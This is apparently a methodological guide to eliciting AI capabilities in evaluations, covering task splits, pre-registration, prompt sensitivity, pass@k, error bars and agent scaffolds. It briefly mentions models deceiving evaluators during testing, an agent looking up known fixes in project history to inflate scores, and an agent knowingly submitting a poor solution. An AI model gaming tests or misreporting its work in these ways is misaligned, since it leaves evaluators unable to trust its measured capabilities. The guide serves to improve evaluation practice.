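The evaluator should then divide the tasks into three non-overlapping sets. As a starting point, the International Network suggests an exploratory set of two to five tasks for trying things by hand, a tuning set of 70–80% of the tasks for comparing methods, and an evaluation set of 20–30% that nobody looks at until the method is final. It calls reporting results on the tuning tasks one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

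Reporting the best prompt's score on the same tasks used to choose it can overstate a model's capability. Suppose twenty prompts each have a true success rate of 50%, and the evaluator tries each one on a different set of 50 tasks. Each measured success rate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the best of the twenty will score about 63% on average. Reporting that figure overstates the model's success rate by about 13 points, because the winning prompt would still average 50% on new tasks.

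Dividing the tasks makes the final score less precise. If an evaluator with 200 tasks uses 4 for exploration, 150 for tuning and 46 for the final test, a final score of 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 14 points either way. Running each task several times averages out the randomness in the model's answers, but it doesn't make up for having few tasks. The International Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute number of tasks usually matters more. An evaluator comparing only two or three methods would do better to save more tasks for the final test, because picking the best of three inflates the score much less than picking the best of twenty.

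The sets must also differ in substance. If a benchmark contains the same puzzle ten times with different numbers, all ten copies belong in one set. If an evaluator sees the final score, changes the prompt and runs the evaluation set again, that set has become a second tuning set.

### Registering the analysis in advance

Pre-registration means recording the research plan before collecting the data. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose a protocol in which a team sets its goals, designs the evaluation, writes a plan, and registers all of this before it starts. The team may change the plan later but must document and justify each change. The International Network describes a demanding version, in which the team reviews and approves both the experiments and a draft of the results report before setting up the model for testing.

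The idea of registering methods in advance comes from fields such as medicine, where regulators in most countries require it before a clinical trial. Carro and colleagues see a similar need in AI, because a company can make its product look better by choosing which benchmarks, comparisons or statistics to publish.

An evaluator can register the search for the best prompt in advance, though not the prompt itself. For example, the evaluator might plan to try up to thirty prompts and three scaffolds at a total cost of $5,000, select whichever scores highest on the tuning set, and run it once on the evaluation set. The plan should also state which failed runs the team will repair and repeat. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, has published guidance on this.

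Registering a plan in advance doesn't make its elicitation methods any stronger. A team that registers one plain prompt and runs it exactly as planned will report its result honestly, but the score will be too low. This matters most in tests of dangerous capabilities, where a low score makes the developer look good. An outside reviewer therefore needs to check both that the team kept to its plan and that the registered methods match those of the assumed user.

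### What the EU asks for and what developers report

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the EU code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Companies that sign it commit to "state-of-the-art" elicitation that minimises the risks of under-elicitation and of deception by the model during the test. At a minimum, their elicitation must match what the relevant misusers could do, and also how people will ordinarily use the model, including the scaffolds and tools they will give it. Matching misusers calls for human-bounding elicitation. The concern with deception calls for generalization-bounding elicitation, but the code sets no equivalent minimum for it.

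Under the European Commission's text, evaluation teams should also have suitable access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They should have enough computing power to repeat runs, and engineers to find software bugs and refusals that would lower the score. The text gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. Companies must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or they have searched and found nobody qualified.

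Two companies could claim to meet these commitments while using very different methods and budgets. The European Commission defines the state of the art as the forefront of research and practice, and mentions fine-tuning, scaffolding and extra computing at test time only as examples. The definition of elicitation also covers propensities, and describes elicitation as enhancing them to find the full range that a model can likely reach. That suits a search for a model's worst behaviour rather than its usual behaviour.

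In the United States, the standards agency NIST has taken a voluntary approach. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments on draft guidance until the end of March 2026. The International Network's document builds on that draft guidance.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what eight developers had reported about elicitation for their leading models at the time. Anthropic reported using a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 without refusal training in its tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and allowed five attempts per question on a virology test. Google DeepMind reported 10 to 50 attempts per task in its cybersecurity tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI allowed twelve attempts on hacking challenges and said that it used custom training, scaffolds and prompting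 for GPT-5 "where relevant", but it didn't specify which evaluations used which techniques, so a reader can't fill in E for any particular GPT-5 score. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of elicitation methods for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud, so we don't know whether they used any.

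## Prompts and repeated sampling

Changing the prompt and sampling several answers require fewer resources than any other elicitation methods, and even a test designed for a novice user scenario has to include them.

### What each prompt technique changes

The clarity of the instructions affects which task the model attempts. If a marking guide requires two side effects of a drug but the question doesn't say so, a model that names only one may well know the second. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen report in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* that the AI Security Institute therefore revises each question together with its marking guide, usually over two or three rounds of trial answers.

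Worked examples show the model what kind of answer the evaluator wants, but they can also lower its accuracy. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) put eight correctly solved logic problems in the prompt, then shuffled their premises and added distracting material. On hard problems, accuracy fell by 9.3% for Qwen2.5-14B and 4.9% for Qwen2.5-72B, while it changed by no more than about 2% for stronger recent models. *From Harm to Help* (2025) found that examples containing long written reasoning lowered reasoning models' scores on difficult maths and science questions, compared with no examples. Evaluators should therefore test reasoning models both with and without examples.

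Step-by-step reasoning lets a model use its own intermediate results, because each step it writes becomes part of the text it continues. Reasoning models reason this way without being asked. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) reports that turning the reasoning off lowered accuracy on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test from 98.8% to 95.5% for GPT-5 and from 97.9% to 95.4% for Claude Opus 4. Reasoning can lower performance when the task is to infer a rule from examples in the prompt. *The Curse of CoT* (2025) attributes part of this loss to the written steps separating the examples from the answer. Performance generally fell as the researchers put more dummy text between the two, and improved substantially when they moved the reasoning before the examples.

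The answer format determines whether the marking program can read the reply. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested five small models on four-option science questions. The models averaged 79.6% with ordinary prompts and 14.2% with a prompt that asked for reasoning first. The program read only the first character of each reply, and replies to the reasoning prompt began with words such as "Let" and "Looking". The researchers then added "Final answer:" to the end of those same replies and had each model supply one letter. The average rose to 80.8%.

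An evaluator can write the start of the model's answer. Because a model continues whatever text it has, an opening such as "Final answer:" makes a preamble or a refusal less likely. The provider has to allow this, and the evaluator has to place the opening after the model's reasoning, or the model will answer without reasoning first.

### How much wording still matters

Ku also compared three prompts: the bare question, an expert persona with a prescribed method, and an instruction to answer with only a letter. The six strongest models' scores differed by less than one percentage point between prompts. Those models had little room to improve, but the scores of two small models, which were around 60%, also changed by no more than 1.5 points.

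A model's average score can stay stable even when its results on individual questions change. When Ku shuffled the answer options, the small models' results changed on 25–30% of the questions, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Some of those results would have changed even if the same prompt had been run again without shuffling.

Wording has a larger effect in mathematics. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that reasons by default, scored 96.3% on a set of competition problems and 92.6% after *Same Question, Different Answers* paraphrased them. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) reworded each problem in about 20 ways and removed random variation by always taking the model's most probable next token. On school maths problems, GPT-OSS-20B scored 94.8% with the original wording. It solved 99.0% of the problems in at least one version, but only 38.0% in every version.

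The 38% looks worse than it is, because a model with an independent 5% chance of error on each of 20 wordings would get all 20 right only 36% of the time, even though no single wording would be hard for it. The results for particular kinds of rewording are more informative. Across eight models, adding white space made 11.7% of correct answers wrong, and turning the problem into a series of smaller questions made 48.9% wrong. Language models wrote, checked and marked the rewordings, and Thakur and colleagues did not have people verify them, so some failures may come from rewordings that lost information.

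Open-ended tasks can be even more sensitive to wording. *AlienBench* (2026) scored the structural novelty of models' writing under six wordings of one request. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged between 3.80 and 6.57 depending on the wording, and GPT-6 Astra between 2.13 and 5.07. Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher under four wordings and GPT-6 Astra under the other two. Each average is based on only ten replies, so chance accounts for part of the variation.

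Reasoning doesn't reliably make models less sensitive to wording. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that score how well a robot's actions fit an instruction. Turning reasoning on made GPT-5.1 more consistent across paraphrases but Claude Sonnet 4.6 less consistent.

One sensible prompt may be enough to measure an average on multiple-choice questions. Ranking models on open-ended work or measuring a preference requires several prompts, and finding out which individual answers depend on wording requires about ten versions. In the experiment by Thakur and colleagues, ten rewordings caught 93% of the problems that the full set exposed, and a single rewording caught 30%.

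### The reasoning-effort setting

Many companies let users choose how much a model reasons before it answers, with settings such as "low" and "high". These settings aren't comparable between companies. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) explains that some developers train the model with a penalty on length, while another interrupts the reasoning when it reaches a limit. The table combines some of the paper's results with scores from *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning, and *Argo-Bench* (2026), a set of data-analysis tasks for agents.

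| Source and test | Model | None | Low | Medium | High | Extra-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, competition maths | GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.3 | 89.7 | 91.3 | 92.3 | 97.0 |
| Sun and colleagues, command-line tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.3 | 76.4 | 76.4 | 85.4 | 82.0 |
| *CaveBench* | GPT-6.1 Sol | – | 59.5 | 67.0 | 74.0 | – |
| *CaveBench* | Gemini 3.8 Flash | – | 15.5 | 21.5 | 8.0 | – |
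| *Argo-Bench* | Gemini 3.8 Flash | – | 18.3 | 26.9 | 26.2 | – |

Turning reasoning on helped GPT-5.6 Terra far more than any further increase in effort did. The highest setting is often but not always the best. Gemini 3.8 Flash lost more than half its score on CaveBench between medium and high effort, though it reasoned only 9% more. The small dips elsewhere in the table are within the margin of error. On Argo-Bench, the GPT-6 and Claude models still gained 1.9 to 11.5 points from high to extra-high effort. Easy tests leave less room for improvement. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 91.6% at both low and medium effort on the older of two computer-use benchmarks, but improved substantially on the harder one.

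A higher effort setting can also raise a model's score without showing more skill. In one set of software tasks, the agent had access to the project's history, which could contain the correct fix. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high, while its success rate rose from 61.4% to 77.3%. After they removed the history and restricted internet access, it solved 59.1% at both settings, though with only 44 tasks they could have missed a real gain of several points. Kimi K3 still improved from 54.5% to 70.5% between its lowest and highest settings.

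Comparing models at different effort settings confuses effort with ability. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), where models had to identify which meaning of a word a sentence used, extra effort raised GPT-5.5's score by 0.6 points and the weaker GPT-5 Nano's by more than seven. The prompt also affects effort. In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026), all three models reasoned more when asked to think deeply or be as certain as possible, regardless of phrasing, while neutral text of the same length changed the amount of reasoning by at most 5%. A report should therefore give both the setting and the prompt, and count the extra reasoning towards the budget.

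### Repeated sampling and pass@k

If a model sometimes solves a problem, more attempts give it more chances. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. An evaluator could estimate it by drawing k answers once and checking them, but the result would depend heavily on luck. Chen and colleagues proposed a steadier method in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). The evaluator draws n answers, where n is at least k, counts the c correct ones, and computes

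$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain no correct answer. To score a whole test, the evaluator averages the result over the questions.

Suppose a model solves a problem in 2 of 20 attempts. The estimate of pass@1 is 2/20, or 10%. The estimate of pass@10 is the chance that ten attempts drawn at random from the 20 include at least one success. They miss both successes only if both are among the ten attempts left out, which has a probability of 10/20 × 9/19, or about 24%, so the estimate is about 76%. Putting the observed 10% into 1 − (1 − p)^k would give only 65%, and Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut underestimates pass@k on average.

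The 76% is still uncertain, because two successes in 20 are compatible with a true success rate from about 1% to 32%, which would put pass@10 between 12% and 98%. Averaging over many problems narrows the range. According to *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), the formula should be used only when the attempts are independent and n is reasonably large relative to k. The paper also describes a misuse in which n is the number of software tests run on a single answer.

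The number of attempts can change which model looks better. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives a made-up example with three problems. One model solves them with probabilities of 0.1%, 70% and 90% per attempt, and the other with 5%, 10% and 25%. With one attempt per problem, the first model solves 53% of the problems on average and the second solves 13%. With 20 attempts, the second solves 84% and the first 67%, because the second has a realistic chance of solving each problem.

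Pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts is correct, describes a usable ability only if someone can find the correct answer among the ten. A programmer can run tests, and a mathematician can use a proof checker. A hacker can see which attempt got in, provided that the failures don't raise an alarm. Someone who needs medical advice usually can't tell which of ten answers is right, so the success rate on a single attempt better describes what the model can do for them. Pass@10 is almost uninformative on four-option questions, since random guessing scores 94%.

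Checkers also make mistakes. Suppose the model is right 10% of the time, and a checker accepts every correct answer and 5% of the wrong ones. Someone who keeps sampling until the checker accepts an answer gets a correct one only 69% of the time, because the model produces nine wrong answers for every correct one.

A good checker can save money. Sun and colleagues ran each task at the lowest effort setting and repeated it at the highest setting tested only if the first answer failed an external check. Compared with always using the highest setting, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on command-line tasks from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut the cost by 17.4%. But only this method had a second attempt and access to the check, so some of the improvement comes from the extra chance.

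### Majority voting and best-of-n

An evaluator without a checker can take the model's most frequent answer. This works when the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and three different wrong answers 20% each, the most frequent answer in a large enough sample will almost always be right, but it will almost always be wrong if the other 60% all goes to the same wrong answer. In the earlier example, the correct answer, which appeared twice, would be the single most frequent only if all 18 wrong ones were different.

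Best-of-n selection uses a scoring model to rate n answers and keeps the highest-rated one. It can therefore select a correct answer that appears only once, and it works on essays and programs, which rarely match word for word. Its success depends on how well the scoring model rates the answers.

Ku compared the methods on 77 questions using a small reasoning model. The model scored 51.9% with one attempt, 55.8% with a vote over five attempts, and 63.6% when a scoring model picked the best of five. The scoring model was trained on 209 other questions with official explanations. Best-of-five beat voting by only six questions, so the size of its advantage is uncertain. On the larger set of 1,037 questions, voting added less than two percentage points for the strongest models, which typically gave the same answer all five times when they were wrong.

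Best-of-n also favours answers that exploit the scoring model's weaknesses, and this risk grows with n. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen warn evaluators who report best-of-n scores to check that the gains come from better answers. If the same model selects the answers and grades them, the score can rise even when the answers don't improve.

### Choosing the best prompt

In the earlier example, twenty prompts each had a true success rate of 50%, and the best one scored about 63% by luck. Testing each prompt on 100 items instead of 50 reduces the standard error of each score to 5 points. The highest of 20 independent scores is on average about 1.87 standard errors above the true rate, so the best prompt would score about 59%. With only three prompts, the highest score is on average 0.85 standard errors above the true rate, or about 54%.

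Researchers usually run all the prompts on the same items, which reduces the inflation in the best score. If the items happen to be easy, all 20 scores rise together, which doesn't help one prompt beat another. When the scores have a correlation of ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.5 lowers the expected best score to about 57%.

Scoring the winning prompt on held-out items removes the remaining inflation from luck, because that luck doesn't carry over to them. The AI Security Institute uses separate sets of questions for tuning, for final testing, and for the worked examples in its prompts. It tunes separately for each model, because some respond well to worked examples while others are more sensitive to the sampling settings.

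Choosing the best wording separately for each question, after the answers have been graded, inflates the score much more. The 99.0% for GPT-OSS-20B was obtained this way. The method is equivalent to pass@k with each rewording as an attempt, and it needs a checker with access to the correct answers.

### Error bars for repeated attempts

Suppose a model attempts 30 problems ten times each. The 300 answers aren't independent, because ten attempts at a hard problem tend to fail together. Treating them as independent makes the error bars too narrow. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Miller gives a correction for groups of related scores, such as several questions about one passage. For repeated attempts, *GYROval* (2026) cites Miller's advice to average the attempts at each question first and compute the standard error from those averages:

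$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\bar{s}_i - \bar{s})^2}$$

Here N is the number of questions, s̄_i is the average score on question i, and s̄ is the average over all questions.

Confidence intervals can be much wider when repeated attempts are grouped by problem than when they are treated as independent. GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning turned off scored 55.3% on 30 competition problems with ten attempts each. Sun and colleagues grouped the attempts by problem and got a 95% confidence interval of 42% to 68%. Treating the 300 answers as independent would give about 50% to 61%.

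Extra attempts at each problem soon add little precision to the average score. Suppose the average score is 50% and two attempts at the same problem have a correlation of 0.5. With 30 problems, the standard error is 9.1 points with one attempt per problem and 6.8 points with ten. Even unlimited attempts would only reduce it to 6.5 points, because the problems themselves are a random sample. The AI Security Institute typically draws five answers per question.

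The standard error formula can fail altogether on a test with few questions. It gives zero for a model that solves 30 out of 30, although the model could easily fail the next problem. The Wilson interval, a common alternative, runs from 89% to 100% in this case. *Position* (2025) advises against the usual error bars on tests with fewer than a few hundred items and proposes Bayesian methods, which can also account for related questions. When two prompts are tested on the same questions, the evaluator should analyse the difference on each question, which can detect smaller effects than comparing two separate intervals.

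### Multiple-choice or open-ended questions

Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark, but the options can help a model find the answer. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), six models averaged 86.9% on news questions with five options and 70–71% on the same questions without options. Random guessing explains little of this gap, because models that guessed whenever they didn't know the answer would still need to know about 84% of the answers to score 86.9%. Most of the difference must come from recognising the right option, ruling out wrong ones, or stricter marking of free-form answers.

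The order of the models stayed largely the same in that test, but *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that several models' ranks changed significantly when the models had to answer without options. It also found that models could often pick the right option without seeing the question. An evaluator with only multiple-choice results can check for this by deleting the questions and measuring how far the score stays above chance.

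Open-ended questions are closer to how people use chatbots, which is one reason the AI Security Institute relies on them more, but the answers are difficult to mark. *Answer Matching* has a language model check whether each reply matches a reference answer, and reports nearly perfect agreement with human markers. A reference answer is less useful for the replies of 100 to 400 words that the institute usually collects, so its experts write detailed marking guides that allow partial credit. A marking model that worked on weaker systems can fail on a stronger one, so when the institute tests a new model, experts typically mark 50 of the answers to each set of questions, and the institute compares their marks with the automatic ones.

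## Scaffolds, tools and token budgets

However it is prompted, a model needs tools and a scaffold to operate them before it can open a spreadsheet or run a program it has written. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides a scaffold into six parts. These parts determine what the model can observe, what stays in its context, when it acts and stops, which actions it can take, where it stores its work, and how the system checks results. An evaluator can change any of them without changing the model's weights.

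### Three common designs

The simplest design is ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", in which the model repeatedly writes some reasoning, takes an action such as a web search, and reads the result. Because each step can respond to the last result, the loop helps when the model lacks a fact or has made a mistake that a tool can expose. But nothing in the loop prompts the model to question its general approach.

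A plan-then-execute scaffold separates planning from acting. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tests a version in which the model first writes a detailed plan without any tools and restates the required answer format. A fresh prompt then gives it the plan and the tools. This can keep the model from losing track of the goal or answering in the wrong format. However, the model plans before it has seen any results, and it may then stick to a bad plan. METR describes a run with a different scaffold in which Claude Opus 4.5 discovered at the last step of a four-step plan that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

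In a plan-act-rate scaffold, the same model plays three roles in turn. As planner it lists the next steps, as actor it carries them out with tools and submits an answer, and as rater it checks whether the answer is correct and in the right format. If the rater rejects the answer, it gives a reason and the planner revises the plan.

The rater doesn't have the correct answer, so it helps only if it accepts correct answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. Suppose an agent answers 60% of questions correctly, and the rater accepts 90% of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones. If each rejected answer gets one more independent attempt, accuracy rises to about 70%. If the rater accepted correct and wrong answers at the same rate, accuracy would stay at 60%.

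METR's Triframe scaffold rates actions instead of answers. Before each action, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several copies propose actions, and others compare and rate them. The scaffold carries out only the highest-rated action, which can prevent mistakes that would waste time or damage files.

### One model, three scaffolds

GAIA is a benchmark for general assistants. Its 466 questions require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace registered predictions before testing five models on 139 of the questions, 53 easier and 86 harder. Each model attempted every question three times with each scaffold. The table shows accuracy on the harder questions and the gap in percentage points between each model's best and worst scaffold. It excludes 314 Claude runs that ended in a software fault.

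| Model | ReAct | Plan-then-execute | Plan-act-rate | Gap, harder questions | Gap, easier questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 24% | 51% | 26 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 71% | 74% | 22 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 82% | 84% | 28 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69% | 86% | 75% | 17 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 82% | 78% | 6 | 4 |

Opus 4.7 scored higher than GPT-5.5 on these questions when both used plan-act-rate. A reader who saw only Opus 4.7's score with ReAct (56%) and GPT-5.5's score with plan-act-rate (78%) would wrongly conclude that GPT-5.5 was much better.

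Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. The gaps for the Claude models did shrink with capability on the easier questions, but on the harder ones the strongest Claude model had the largest gap of all. A statistical test on the combined data rejected the prediction. Starace also predicted that plan-act-rate would beat ReAct only on the harder questions. This held for the three Claude models, where plan-act-rate led by 19 to 28 points on those questions, but the differences for Gemini and GPT-5.5 were within the margin of error. Starace expected plan-then-execute to help with questions that came with a document, but found no reliable advantage, though only 16 questions included a document.

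Starace ran an existing ReAct implementation unmodified, with a web browser instead of a search tool and without a text editor, so the 28-point gap for Opus 4.7 reflects both the loop and the tools. ReAct also averaged 22 tool calls per attempt on the harder questions, compared with 9 for plan-act-rate and 6 for plan-then-execute, and some of that difference may come from navigating pages one at a time.

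Plan-then-execute and plan-act-rate had identical tools, so comparing them isolates the effect of the scaffold's design. On the harder questions, they differed by 26 points for Haiku 4.5, 11 for Gemini, and 1 to 4 for the other three models. Among the Claude models, the weakest was by far the most sensitive to the design, which fits the prediction that Starace rejected. The experiment doesn't settle whether stronger models depend less on their scaffolds.

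Missing data adds to the uncertainty. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 348 did not finish. All of these were Claude runs, and nearly all used the two planning scaffolds. If they count as failures, the gap for Opus 4.7 falls from 28 points to 14. The 28-point figure assumes that the missing runs would have succeeded as often as the rest. That may be too optimistic, because most of them ended after an error in fetching a web page, and questions that depend on pages that are hard to fetch may be harder than average.

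Starace also turned reasoning off for every model to control costs, although the registered plan had it on. A reasoning model already writes intermediate steps before it acts, so a scaffold that prompts the model to plan might help less with reasoning on.

### Smaller differences between coding harnesses

Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised their coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, for their own models, but in February 2026 METR found no statistically significant difference between the time horizons measured with these agents and with general-purpose scaffolds. It compared Claude Code with ReAct for Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe for GPT-5. To estimate the role of chance, METR used a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new sample from the existing results and recalculates the time horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%.

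The comparison may understate what the commercial products can do. They mainly serve people who check in on the work, whereas METR's tasks run without anyone present. GPT-5 with Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to reply. METR also used the standard GPT-5. It thinks the GPT-5-Codex variant might work much better with the Codex harness, but doubts that the time horizon would more than double.

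In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran each of two models with three open-source harnesses on the same 50 command-line tasks. They kept the instructions nearly identical and allowed 15 minutes per task.

| Harness | Qwen 3.6 Plus, solved | Tokens per solved task | MiniMax M2.5, solved | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,000 | 38% | 37,000 |
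| OpenHands | 50% | 841,000 | 46% | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,148,000 | 46% | 1,547,000 |

Each model's success rate differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, including tokens from failed runs. With both models, Goose tended to stop when it was stuck, OpenHands often submitted a wrong solution or ran out of turns, and OpenCode more often ran out of time.

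OpenCode took only about 1.2 times as many turns as Goose, so most of the difference must come from the number of tokens per turn. A harness normally sends the whole history back to the model on every turn, so the model processes any extra text in one turn again on every later turn. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, the model writes or receives 20,000 new tokens over 20 turns, but it processes 210,000 in total.

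Part of the fortyfold difference may come from how the harnesses count tokens. With Qwen, the published figures imply about 750 tokens per turn for Goose and 26,000 for OpenCode. A call that contains the instructions, tool descriptions and history would normally need far more than 750 tokens, so Goose's total may leave out the text it resends. Vats and Golev acknowledge that counting methods may contribute to the difference, but consider the ratio robust because Goose reports totals.

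### Why the sizes differ

These results conflict less than they seem to. On Starace's harder questions, every model except Haiku 4.5 did worst with ReAct, which had different tools. By contrast, METR, like Vats and Golev, compared established harnesses that all let a model run commands, see the output and change its files. Once a model has what a coding task requires, the remaining design choices seem to affect its success rate much less, though they can still greatly affect cost.

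Differences grow when one of the scaffolds is a poor fit. With the same tools, Haiku 4.5 scored about half as high with plan-then-execute as with plan-act-rate. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, cite leaderboard results in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a set of software tasks with SWE-Agent, which is made for such work, and 34% with a general-purpose scaffold. On a harder set, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standardised scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code. METR found that Claude Code did no better than ReAct, but this doesn't contradict the Opus 4.5 result because the baselines and tasks were different.

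Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that among models of similar strength, the harness often matters more than the model on long tasks. They point out that six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another on the harder set when all used the standardised scaffold, while changing the harness moved Opus 4.5's score by 9.5 points. But such comparisons depend on which harnesses and models are included, because adding a single weak one of either kind widens the spread for that kind. In Vats and Golev's experiment, changing the model moved the success rate by 4 to 10 points, about as much as changing the harness.

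Even three equally good scaffolds would usually show some gap between the best and worst scores by chance, because that gap can't be negative. A small test can also miss a real difference. The largest gap that Vats and Golev found was 8 points, between Goose and OpenCode, and with 50 tasks its 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 18 points.

### What one score refers to

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that a player has to work out without instructions. Scores depend on how many actions the player needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the same model scored 62.7% on one harness and 99.9% on another.

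Under the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which replaces a long history with a shorter version. The two headline scores come from different effort settings, but that explains little of the gap. At maximum effort the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, and with reasoning turned off they were 35.2% and 96.7%. With reasoning off, the model should have little private reasoning to preserve, so other parts of the context handling presumably account for much of the difference.

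OpenAI had reported a similar effect for an earlier model in July. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness. With retained reasoning and compaction, it scored 38.3% and wrote about a sixth as many tokens. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's results for Astra show the same pattern.

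Astra's two scores are both valid, but they measure different things. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under identical conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model performs with the context features its developer built for it. An evaluator who wants to know what a customer could achieve with Astra should use the higher score, because OpenAI's customers can turn these features on. Comparing one model's Provider Adapter score with another's Standard score is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

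A scaffold can also do so much of the task that the score hardly reflects the model. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examined a benchmark that requires agents to download trade records from an unreliable service and clean them up. The scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result automatically. Agents based on Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. The marking program also gave invented records the same mark as correct ones. When the team left decisions about retries, duplicates and submission to the models and compared the submitted records with the true ones, scores for eight models ranged from 0 to 0.974 out of 1.

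Following the script's example, an evaluator can easily check any scaffold by replacing the model with a fixed rule and running the test again. If the score barely changes, the test is a poor measure of the model. The Provider Adapter for ARC-AGI-3 differs in kind from this scaffold because the model still has to choose every move.

### Compute-equivalent gain

A gain of ten points means different things on different tests, so researchers have looked for a common scale. Davidson and colleagues proposed one in 2023, in work that Epoch AI's *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023) summarises. The compute-equivalent gain of a technique is the factor by which developers would have to increase a model's original training compute to get the same improvement. If S(C) is the score of a model trained with compute C, and S_e(C) is its score with technique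 e, then the gain is the number k for which

$$S(kC) = S_e(C)$$

For example, suppose ten times as much training compute raises benchmark scores by 10 points, and a scaffold raises them by 7. The scaffold's compute-equivalent gain is then 10^0.7, or about 5.

Davidson and colleagues surveyed scaffolds, prompting, tools, ways of selecting answers, and better data for fine-tuning. Typical gains were equivalent to using 5 to 30 times more training compute. Setting up a technique always cost less than 10% as much as the original training, and often less than 0.1%. Most techniques didn't make the model more expensive to run, but some made it up to about 100 times more expensive. Epoch AI concluded that developers should leave a safety margin below dangerous capability levels, because later techniques will improve models already in use.

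Those estimates describe the models and scaffolds of 2023. The measure is hard to apply to current ones because it requires a curve of scores against training compute for otherwise similar models. Each result also applies only to the benchmark used. For some tools the measure has no finite value, because no amount of extra training would let a model without internet access look up this morning's news.

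More recent estimates compare prices instead of training compute. In 2026, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed leaderboard data for 18 models, most of which had run with more than one scaffold. In the best cases, switching from a general-purpose scaffold to one made for the benchmark gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the price. They estimate that better algorithms cut the price of a given level of performance about tenfold each year, so a switch like this could be worth two years of algorithmic progress. This saving isn't a compute-equivalent gain, which measures how much extra training compute would have the same effect.

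The hundredfold figure also depends heavily on the baseline, a scaffold in which the model has to write Python code for every action. The specialised scaffolds may be so closely fitted to their benchmarks that they wouldn't help elsewhere. The same change of scaffold helped some models and hurt others. On GAIA, a pair of models had only a 58% chance of ranking in the same order under two scaffolds, compared with 50% if the rankings were random.

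### Whether the token budget is large enough

An evaluator can use existing runs to see whether a token limit is holding the score down. For each run i, let t_i be the number of tokens the agent had used when it finished. The score at a smaller budget b is the share of the N runs that had succeeded by then:

$$S(b) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{run } i \text{ succeeded and } t_i \le b]$$

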